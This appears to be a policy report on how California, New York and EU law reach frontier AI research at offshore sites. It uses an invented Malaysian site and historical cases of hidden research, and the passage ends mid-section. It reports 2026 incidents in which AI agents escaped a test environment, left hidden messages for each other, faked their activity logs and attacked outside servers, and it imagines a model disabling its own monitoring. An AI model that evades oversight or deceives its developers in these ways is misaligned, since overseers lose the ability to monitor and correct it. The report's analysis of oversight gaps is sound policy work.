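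SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and it places further duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither test depends on where the chips are, so a California company that trains its model abroad appears to remain covered. California can also enforce the law against such a company, because its headquarters, managers and bank accounts are in the state.

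The company could still challenge this. California courts presume that a state law doesn't apply to conduct outside California unless lawmakers clearly meant it to, and the company could reply to any order that a foreign subsidiary did the training abroad. The law counts affiliates' revenue as part of a company's own, so a company can't split itself up to stay below $500 million. But that rule doesn't by itself make the parent responsible for a subsidiary's model. The official's best evidence would be that managers in California planned the run or that researchers there use the model.

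The US Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate business elsewhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states, and rejected the idea that such effects almost automatically make a law invalid. Requiring a California company to report on its own model looks easier to defend than rules that affect farms in other states.

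New York's law has a clearer geographic limit, covering frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in New York". This is broad for products, because a company that wants American customers can hardly leave out New York. A company can more easily avoid the law for an internal model, by keeping the work and the users out of the state. One researcher in Manhattan who helps train the model might bring it under the law, but no court has decided how small a part counts.

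Federal action could override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so this would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. As of October 2026, federal action had not displaced New York's law, which was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and it appears not to have displaced California's either. An official should check whether this has changed before relying on either law.

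No general federal law takes their place either. A federal order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked. The bill in Congress that Kwon and Casper discuss would cover developers of advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a research model at a foreign site. But the bill's main sanction applies only when a model leaves the company, so it would do little about a model that stays inside.

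### Lawful avoidance

A company that dislikes a law may look for ways to comply with its wording and defeat its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion, and classify the ways it could happen under the EU AI Act:

- Scope. The company arranges its work so that the law doesn't apply at all. For example, it runs an AI system outside Europe and has a person there make the final decision, so that it can claim that no AI output enters the EU.
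- Exemptions. The company presents its work as scientific research or releases a model as open source without giving away much of value.
- Categories. The company accepts that the law applies but puts itself in a less demanding category. For example, it presents a system for schools as a general-purpose model, because the rules for high-risk systems are stricter.

The examples from other industries are persuasive. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a small car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks.

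There is much less evidence about AI. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the law is new and few cases of avoidance are on record, so their list is mainly predictions. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for a system or model and add up to 17% to development costs. For a company that spends close to $1 billion on a frontier model, €400,000 is trivial, so it would have more reason to avoid delays and disclosure than to save on paperwork.

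Moving servers is the tactic most relevant to a remote site, but it may not work well. When Google faced a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric data law, it argued that the conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois. Recital 22 of the AI Act similarly extends the law to foreign companies whose output is meant for use in Europe. Moving the servers could matter more for copyright, because it's unclear whether EU copyright law covers training abroad.

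Research exemptions may be easier to misuse. Yew and colleagues describe a company that classifies its work as research while knowing that some of the results could end up in products. An inspector who visited during the research phase might find nothing wrong.

A company can also stay below a compute threshold. Ansari describes research on four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute each time the model answers. In one illustration, a capability that normally needs 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute when it answers. A remote site could then do the same research without crossing the American thresholds, although it would need more chips to run the model.

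### Special economic zones, ships and orbit

A company could also look for a place with weak law. Special economic zones are the most practical choice, because they have roads, power and workers. In most zones, the host state offers lower taxes and simpler customs rules but keeps its criminal law and its police. Some states allow more, as Honduras did in 2013 when it passed a law that let investors set up zones with their own regulations and courts. Its Congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024. A host state can take back this freedom, but doing so may be expensive. The company behind Próspera, the best-known of the Honduran zones, is seeking almost $11 billion from Honduras in arbitration.

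States also have authority over research sites at sea. A coastal state has authority over the waters up to 12 nautical miles from its shore and exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles out. On the high seas beyond that, a ship is under the law of the state where it is registered. The owner can choose a country with undemanding rules, such as Panama or Liberia, but has to register the ship somewhere, because other navies may board a ship with no nationality. The ship also needs fuel and must eventually enter a port, where it comes under the port state's authority.

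The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what private companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities. A company that puts its chips in orbit to escape regulation would therefore need a government's permission first. Nobody could inspect the chips after launch, though, so an overseer would have to do its work on the ground. Size is another obstacle, since generating 100 megawatts would take about 0.3 square kilometers of solar panels at 25% efficiency in constant sunlight.

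A home state keeps its authority over its own companies and citizens in all of these places. The United States, for example, still has authority over an American company that trains a model on a Liberian ship. To escape that authority as well, the owners would have to move the company to another country, and perhaps move there themselves.

### HavenCo and the limits of leaving

HavenCo tried to run computers beyond the reach of ordinary law. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about 12 kilometers off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former British army officer, had occupied the platform in 1967 and declared it an independent principality. HavenCo offered to host almost anything except child pornography, spam and malicious hacking. It argued that Sealand didn't have to follow copyright treaties because it had not signed any.

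The legal basis had been weak for years. In 1968 an English court declined to hear a firearms case about Sealand because the platform stood outside British territorial waters, which then extended three nautical miles. Britain extended them to 12 in 1987, which put Sealand inside them. No state recognizes Sealand as a country.

HavenCo attracted few customers, many of them gambling sites. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, left in 2002 after a dispute with the Bates family, and the company's website went offline in 2008. The business failed by itself, so Britain didn't have to send police.

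HavenCo shows how much a business in such a place still needs from countries on land. Its servers needed network connections, fuel and spare parts, and its staff came and went through Britain. Its customers and their bank accounts were in countries whose courts could put pressure on them without access to the servers. The example can't show what a court would have decided about HavenCo itself, or whether Britain would have used force.

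An AI site would depend on other countries even more than HavenCo did. HavenCo needed a few racks of ordinary servers, while a frontier training site needs tens of thousands of scarce chips from very few suppliers. Unlike HavenCo, a company that uses its model only for internal research doesn't need outside customers for it. But the company still needs money, staff and new chips, and it probably wants to sell something that the research makes possible.

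### The invented case: claims on the Malaysian site

In this invented case, the California company's Malaysian subsidiary owns the site, and the company uses the model only for its own research. The chips are American-designed, and the company has no staff in Europe or New York.

| Ground | Who has a claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia, over the building, the power supply and staff on site; California, over staff and managers there | Malaysia has no hold on copies of the weights elsewhere |
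| Nationality | The United States, over the parent company | The subsidiary is legally Malaysian |
| Effects | Any country that the model harms | Nothing has happened yet |
| Sale into a market | Nobody, on account of the model itself | The company doesn't sell it |
| Exported goods | The United States, over the chips | The claim doesn't extend to the research as such |

The two countries' claims overlap most on the site's records. An American authority could order the parent to produce logs from Malaysia, but Malaysian law might restrict what the subsidiary can send. The two governments would then have to agree on who can see which records.

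California has the clearest AI law to apply, because the invented company is above both thresholds in SB 53. The weakness in California's case is that the company could argue that only its subsidiary developed the model. That argument looks weak if the parent planned the training run and its researchers in California use the model. If the subsidiary hired its own team and keeps the model in Malaysia, California's case is much weaker. The US government has a stronger claim to the parent but no general law on frontier AI.

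The EU and New York have no obvious claim. That could change if the hypothetical company gave a researcher in Paris access to the model or hired an engineer in Manhattan to help train it. The EU might also have a claim if the model became essential to a service the company sells in Europe, since the Commission's guidelines count some internal uses of that kind as placing a model on the market. In each case, the official would need to know about an arrangement inside the company before applying the law.

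## Getting reports on research that is never released

When a law applies to a site, officials learn about the research there mostly from the company's own reports. Current laws require the fullest of these reports when a company releases a model. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a company "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party. It must then publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses. A large company must also summarize its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish such a report, however capable the model is.

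In April 2025, Stix and colleagues reported that "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts they had examined from the United States and the EU. California's SB 53, which the governor signed five months later, rules out that reading in the state. Like New York's RAISE Act, it covers internal use through separate, weaker duties.

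### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the bill in Congress as they stood in January 2026. They found the same three gaps in all four: unclear scope, fixed assessment dates, and information that only the company holds.

The scope is unclear because research and use overlap. An AI system that writes code for its successor is doing useful work and is also part of an experiment. California and New York require a review when a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could give a model to a team of 20 researchers for a month and argue that the use was not yet extensive.

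Fixed assessment dates suit products, which customers want to stay the same for a while, better than internal models, which can change every day. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. The company may also have made several variants for different jobs, none of which matches the model it assessed. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, handles this better by tying new assessments to events such as access to additional tools. But the company still decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

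A regulator normally establishes that the law applies, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish that the law applies to an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do and how the staff use it. Only the company knows these things, and the regulator can't demand them until it has established that the law applies. Kwon and Casper point out that under the bill in Congress, a company could break its duty to take part in federal testing for years, and nobody would find out unless an insider spoke up or the company released the model.

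Power and chip records from outside the company can't prove that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they may give an official good enough grounds to ask the company about it. The law determines whether the company has to answer, and SB 53 gives the state office that receives the reports no power of its own to demand documents.

### California's summaries and incident reports

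California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they inform the office in writing. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

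A summary omits most of what an expert would want to check, including test results, methods and logs. The law also doesn't require the summary to state the model's name, the amount of compute or the location of the work. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for companies' public disclosures either, and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

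*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Government verification is largely missing so far. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for checking whether a summary is accurate. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but an official would need another source of information to recognize one.

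Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
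- A company loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The list is short for a law meant to give early warning. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the company would probably have nothing to report under the first category. A model that took over part of a company's network would count only if it injured someone or met the rather demanding conditions on deception.

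The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of the reporting law. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test environment, left hidden messages for each other, faked parts of their own activity logs and attacked another company's servers. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that not every cybersecurity incident at an AI company is reportable under the law.

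The text of the law is more open to dispute than this suggests. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. The office could still be right, because the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the company makes that judgment first, and the state may never hear about an incident that the company decides falls short. The chair of the Assembly committee that held the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

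OpenAI itself has since called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Engadget). *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York's register

New York deals with part of the circular problem by making companies identify themselves. *A. 9449*, the New York State Legislature's bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its main owners and three contacts who must answer officials' questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the state publishes a list of companies that have filed.

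An official can learn from the form whom to call, but nothing about the models. The company has to list its headquarters and its New York offices but can leave out its data centers. A company with a large site abroad would fill in the same form as one without.

New York also allows less time for incident reports. A company has 72 hours after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second condition, a company can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, so it gets faster reports about the same few events.

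New York has two further advantages. Its regulator must agree before a company replaces the three-month schedule with another one. The regulator can also consider adding reporting requirements through its own rules, so it could ask for each site's location and computing capacity without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, and the Legislature would have to adopt them.

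### The EU's requests for information

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask a company for documents. It gained this power on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month.

The legal news site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of such models and saw the process at first hand, and because 24 August was a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday.

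According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. One set asked about the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

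These requests can yield more detail than the American summaries, because the AI Office can ask for any additional information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model. But the first requests focused on models that companies already offer. The AI Office also has to know what to ask about, because a company doesn't have to mention a model that no question covers.

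Another rule in the AI Act could help, because it requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or after the company learns that it will. If the model stays inside the company, the same doubts apply to this duty as to the rest of the act.

The Code of Practice requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. According to Kwon and Casper, the detailed report with test results is due only when a company places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper also argue that Recital 97 of the AI Act counts most internal models as being on the market. If it does, this gap may be narrower than they suggest, because the company arguably owes the detailed report for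 those models too.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials learn which companies are covered | No register | Companies register | Companies notify the Commission above 10^25 operations |
| Regular reports on internal use | Summary every three months, or on the company's own schedule | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Description of safety procedures; detailed report once a model counts as on the market |
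| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | Throughout the model's life |
| Underlying test data | Not required | Not required | On request |
| Left to the company's judgment | What "extensive" use means | What "extensive" use means | Whether a change is "material" |

### Trade secrets, redactions and confidentiality

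The public sees much less than officials do. Under SB 53, summaries of the risks of internal use, incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff who need the information may read the reports on internal use. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report on incidents that combines the figures and omits the companies' names. The news organization CalMatters (2025) concluded that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

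Companies can also black out parts of the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't specify who may ask to see the full version. Foreign law isn't one of the permitted reasons, so a company couldn't redact a document just because the host state treats the site as secret.

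Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Their training methods and tests cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor who read about them could save much of that money. Kwon and Casper accept that companies may reasonably fear leaks, security breaches at the regulator and disclosure under public records laws. A description of how a model got around its controls could also help an attacker. These reasons are strong for model weights, training methods and unfixed security flaws, but much weaker for the fact that a model exists, the size of the training run or the date of an accident, none of which would teach a competitor much.

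The reasons for keeping research secret apply less to a regulator than to the public. Banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give their regulators confidential data. California has set up a confidential channel for AI companies too, but summaries are all the law requires them to send through it.

Confidentiality also limits what the two governments concerned with a remote site can tell each other. California may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. This permission does not extend to foreign governments or cover summaries of internal-use risk, so an official in the host country who asks what California has learned may get no answer. New York's regulator may pass both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that might include foreign governments.

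SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a company and the federal government. A contract for classified work at a site could therefore forbid reports that the law would otherwise require.

Private agreements can also restrict outside investigators. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face break-in, but they had to limit their work to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report revealed a lot about the agents but very little about OpenAI's decisions.

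### Whistleblowers

If a failure never affects anyone outside the site, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

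Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Its directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not receive that one.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a safety researcher but probably not a programmer who happens to see a model copying itself to another server. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, but a dangerous experiment may be legal. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

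SB 53 doesn't mention contractors, who do much of the work at a data center. A 2016 federal trade secrets law protects employees and contractors from being sued for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation. But it doesn't stop the company from ending a whistleblower's contract, and it doesn't apply to disclosures to a foreign government. An American engineer who warned the host state's regulator about a danger there might have less protection than one who warned an American official.

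SB 53 also doesn't address employees abroad. Its requirement to post notices in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer" suggests a broad reach, but the presumption against applying California law abroad may still exclude them. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that the American law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies didn't cover Ruben Carnero, because he was a foreign employee working abroad for foreign subsidiaries. Carnero, an Argentine, worked for Boston Scientific's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil, and said he lost his job for telling the American parent company about false sales figures. Courts might decide differently under SB 53, but employees at remote sites can't count on that.

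The EU accepts reports from a wider group. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is open to engineers, contractors and compliance staff with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The AI Office's general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

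The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors and suppliers' staff, and the AI Act applies the directive when someone reports a breach of the Act. This does little for someone who works in Asia for an Asian subsidiary, because courts in EU countries would have trouble ordering that company to rehire anyone. Anonymity may help such a person more than a right to sue, but if only a few people know a fact, the company can guess who reported it. The report also has to concern something EU law covers.

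### How long companies knew about incidents

Two incidents in 2026, neither involving an offshore site, give a rough measure of how long outsiders wait to learn of problems. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice in September. Google confirmed in September that intrusions had occurred during a test in May.

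In the Medicare case, OpenAI apparently took between one and three months to discover what its agent had done, and the outside world learned of it between a day and two months after that. Reporting deadlines shorten only the second delay. If OpenAI made its discovery on 31 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 15 September and New York's 72-hour deadline on 3 September. But probably neither law would have required a report, because access to a portal is a critical safety incident only if it leads to serious harm or the model deceives its developer in the way the law describes.

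In Google's case, three to five months passed between the test and the confirmation. The dates don't show when the company found out, so it may have known and said nothing for a much shorter time. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that the incident was previously undisclosed and that SB 53 didn't cover it either.

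These few cases aren't a representative sample, because nobody can count the incidents that are still secret. They also all left traces on other people's systems, and a failure inside a closed site abroad might not. For such a site, the wait would therefore probably be longer than three to five months.

### Proposals for better reports

Kwon and Casper suggest extending California's confidential reports to include the underlying data and methods, with criteria for an adequate risk assessment. The state would then need secure systems and staff who could understand the material. They also suggest replacing vague terms such as "extensive" with a test of whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than a public product. This test targets the right systems, but regulators would still depend on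 the company's description of them.

The alternative is a numerical limit, such as one on the total compute that a company uses to run a model internally. Such a limit is easier to check and harder to manipulate, although it may cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It is useful for distant sites because an official can compare the reported figure with the site's power supply. A company that reports very little use of its model at a 100-megawatt site has to explain what else the chips are doing.

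Stix and colleagues addressed their five recommendations to companies:

- Test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that their developers don't intend, before using them internally.
- Set rules on which employees may use the most advanced systems, and for what.
- Create a team and a board to supervise internal use.
- Give selected officials and cleared staff a "system card" on each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins.
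- Prepare emergency plans together with governments.

The early system card would help an overseer most because it would arrive before the work starts. It would have to be short and quick to produce, since OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two weeks after its training began. Companies might also have to update it often.

None of this is compulsory, so companies need a reason to agree. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for transparency. The home state can't offer electricity to a site abroad, but the host state can, and it could make such reports a condition of the grid connection.

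### The invented case: reports from the Malaysian site

In this invented case, assume that SB 53 applies to the California company, which the company might dispute.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | The site and the model |
| Summary of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Test data, compute and location |
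| Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Most failures that injure nobody |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | An authority with jurisdiction, probably in Malaysia | 24 hours after discovery | The law doesn't name the authority |
| Transparency report | Nobody | None, because the company deploys nothing | Everything |

The hypothetical company probably doesn't have to send reports to New York, the EU or the US federal government. California has no duty to tell Malaysian officials what the summaries contain.

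The company could also start and finish the training run between two quarterly summaries, because the site needs about 41 days to reach 10^26 operations on the earlier estimate. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the company could argue that an unfinished model isn't covered until it passes that mark, even if researchers already use early versions and something goes wrong.

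Suppose a safety researcher at the hypothetical subsidiary sees the model disable its own monitoring, and her managers decide this isn't serious enough to report. She would be a covered employee if she worked for the parent company in California, but in Malaysia she may not be. Malaysia's whistleblower law protects people who report criminal or disciplinary offences to a Malaysian agency, and a breach of California's reporting rules is probably neither. She could write to the AI Office anonymously, but it might have no authority over the model.

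## How earlier offshore and secret research was hidden and exposed

The AI incidents of 2026 became known within months, largely because they left traces on other people's computers. Earlier research at closed or distant sites often stayed hidden for years or decades. Some of the governments and companies behind it had to open their files after losing a war or a lawsuit, so historians can now study in detail what they hid and what overseers at the time tried.

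The four cases differ in what kept outsiders from examining the work. Germany in the 1920s moved forbidden military work to countries that the inspectors monitoring it couldn't enter. The tobacco company Philip Morris bought a laboratory abroad so that it could deny knowing the results. The US government classified the atomic bomb project and kept it from most of Congress. American-funded virus research in Wuhan was not secret, but the funder had no power to demand the laboratory's records.

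### Germany's submarine designers and pilots

After Germany lost the First World War, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned it from having submarines or an air force. Germany kept up its skills in both by sending people to countries that had not signed the treaty.

In July 1922 a group of German shipyards, including Krupp and Vulcan, opened a design office in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, or IvS (Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding"). Hans Techel, who had led Krupp's submarine designers since 1907, ran the engineering staff, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Krupp eventually sent about forty engineers there, War History Online reports. They designed submarines for Turkey, Spain, Finland and other countries. The German navy helped pay for the office, and Karl Bartenbach, a former German submarine officer, was one of its main administrators,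 according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island.

IvS was a Dutch company with real customers, so it could operate openly and had to hide only its funding and its purpose. It also had some legal cover, because Article 191 of the treaty prohibited building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", and IvS built nothing there. Its work clearly defeated the purpose of the ban, but the Allies would have had to argue that point against a company in a neutral country.

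The main benefit for the German navy was that its designers stayed in practice. In 1933 a Finnish shipyard launched a small IvS submarine that became the model for Germany's first new class. On 18 June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines again. The German navy put its first one into service 11 days later, so it must have started building well before the agreement.

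Germany and the Soviet Union made secret military agreements in 1922, and from 1925 the German army trained pilots and tested aircraft at a flying school and test center in Lipetsk, south of Moscow. Officers left the army on paper before they traveled and rejoined when they came back. Some aircraft flew to Lipetsk disguised as mail planes. The site had its own customs office, so parts didn't have to pass through the usual border posts, where someone might have noticed them. To pay for the site, the Defense Ministry asked parliament for more money than it needed for things like parts and labor, and spent the surplus on secret programs. Members of parliament approved the money without knowing that the school existed.

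In the autumn of 1924, Allied inspectors carried out more than 800 inspections in Germany in six weeks. German liaison officers often warned a site before the inspectors arrived. But better inspections would not have found Lipetsk or IvS, because the inspectors had no authority outside Germany. They left for good on 31 January 1927. They concluded in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, and Britain and France did little in response.

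By then, newspapers had made part of the story public. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on Germany's military cooperation with the Soviet Union, and two weeks later Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat, described it in the German parliament. The government fell the next day. Yet the inspectors went home within two months, and the school at Lipetsk stayed open until 1933. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper looked into the finances of a failing film company and uncovered a secret navy fund, which had also supported IvS. In 1929 the magazine Die Weltbühne hinted at the secret air training. A German court later sentenced the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's writer to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

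Germany announced its new air force in March 1935, ten years after the school opened. Much of the detail came out only after 1945, when the Allies searched captured records for the Nuremberg trials. *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*, an outline by the German general Scherff that is now among the trial documents, lists evasion of the treaty and secret rearmament among its subjects. So the records on IvS became available 23 years after the office opened. But the Allies had enough information to object much earlier, and their failure to act was probably due more to a lack of will than to German secrecy.

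### Philip Morris's laboratory in Cologne

Until the late 1960s, Philip Morris relied mostly on other people's research to learn what smoking does to the body. In 1969 Helmut Wakeham, one of its vice-presidents, proposed a laboratory within the company to do its own animal experiments. The chairman, Joseph Cullman, had serious doubts, but he came to see contract research in Europe as less likely to cause trouble in the United States. When INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, came up for sale in 1970, Wakeham recommended buying it as a place to "do some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country".

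In *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?*, Diethelm, Rielle and McKee (2005) used Philip Morris's own documents to reconstruct what followed. The company bought the laboratory, INBIFO, through a Swiss subsidiary to make its involvement less obvious. From 1972 a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, coordinated between the laboratory and the American headquarters. Officially he was a consultant to another Swiss subsidiary, which paid him. A confidential document from 1972 shows that Philip Morris alone approved new studies and would simply inform Rylander of its decisions.

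In 1977 a researcher at Philip Morris's Swiss center suggested sending samples directly to Cologne. A senior executive reprimanded him, told him to keep using Neuchâtel, Switzerland, as a stopover, and suggested a dummy address in Cologne if that was too inconvenient. The executive also asked him to retrieve every copy of his letter. A handwritten note, which court papers attribute to the research executive Thomas Osdene, says that telexes will be destroyed and asks for important documents to be sent to his home, where he would act on them and then destroy them. Ian Uydess, a former employee, declared in 1996 that hardly anyone at Philip Morris knew anything about INBIFO, and described an "inner company" that worked on a need-to-know basis.

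INBIFO's most important results concerned sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that bystanders breathe. In 1982 the laboratory reported that rats needed two to four times as much mainstream smoke, the kind a smoker inhales, to show the same effects as sidestream smoke. Diethelm and colleagues traced more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. The laboratory's researchers appear to have published no paper on the subject until 1994. Meanwhile, the industry continued to dispute that secondhand smoke was harmful.

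American overseers had few ways to find out about tobacco companies' hidden research. The Food and Drug Administration had no authority over tobacco until 2009. Congress could question executives, but hearings work poorly when only the witnesses know which files exist. In 1994, a House committee questioned the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies under oath. Each testified that nicotine wasn't addictive, although it had been called addictive in internal documents going back to 1963.

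Courts were a bigger threat to the company, because a party to an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other side. In 1990 Philip Morris asked its lawyers whether files in Cologne were immune from such demands, and they advised that the files were not. The lawyers took some comfort from practical obstacles, since Philip Morris returned the laboratory's product reports to Cologne after reading them, and most of the records there were on computers and in German. Because the files had little legal protection, the laboratory's secrecy depended on opponents not knowing what to ask for.

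INBIFO began to publish more about tobacco around this time. Of the 53 papers it listed from 1972 to 1989, only eight mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer, compared with 48 of 76 from 1990 to 1998. Diethelm and colleagues suggest that the legal advice may explain the change. That is plausible, but a count of titles can't establish why INBIFO published more. Several of the later papers cast doubt on the methods that other scientists used to measure exposure to smoke.

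Lawsuits eventually exposed the arrangement. In 1998, 28 years after Philip Morris bought the laboratory, a settlement with the state of Minnesota required tobacco companies to make millions of pages of internal records public. In 2001 Diethelm and Rielle publicly accused Rylander of having secret links to the industry, and he sued them for libel. A Geneva court found in December 2003 that their statements were true. Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, who was a witness in the case, are hardly neutral, but they quote documents that anyone can check. The record probably understates what happened, because people at the company destroyed some of their messages.

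The company may not have completely changed its methods. *Keep it a secret*, a peer-reviewed study, examines 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate. According to the University of Bath's *Philip Morris International has secretly funded Japanese academics*, the documents date from 2012 to 2020 and show that the company secretly funded Kyoto University researchers who studied how people quit smoking. The funding was revealed only by a leak, because the researchers were outside the company and no lawsuit had opened its recent files.

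### The Manhattan Project's company-run sites

The US government owned the wartime atomic bomb project, but companies ran many of its sites. The chemical company DuPont very reluctantly agreed to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

President Roosevelt gave the order in a short note that asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even that a secret project existed.

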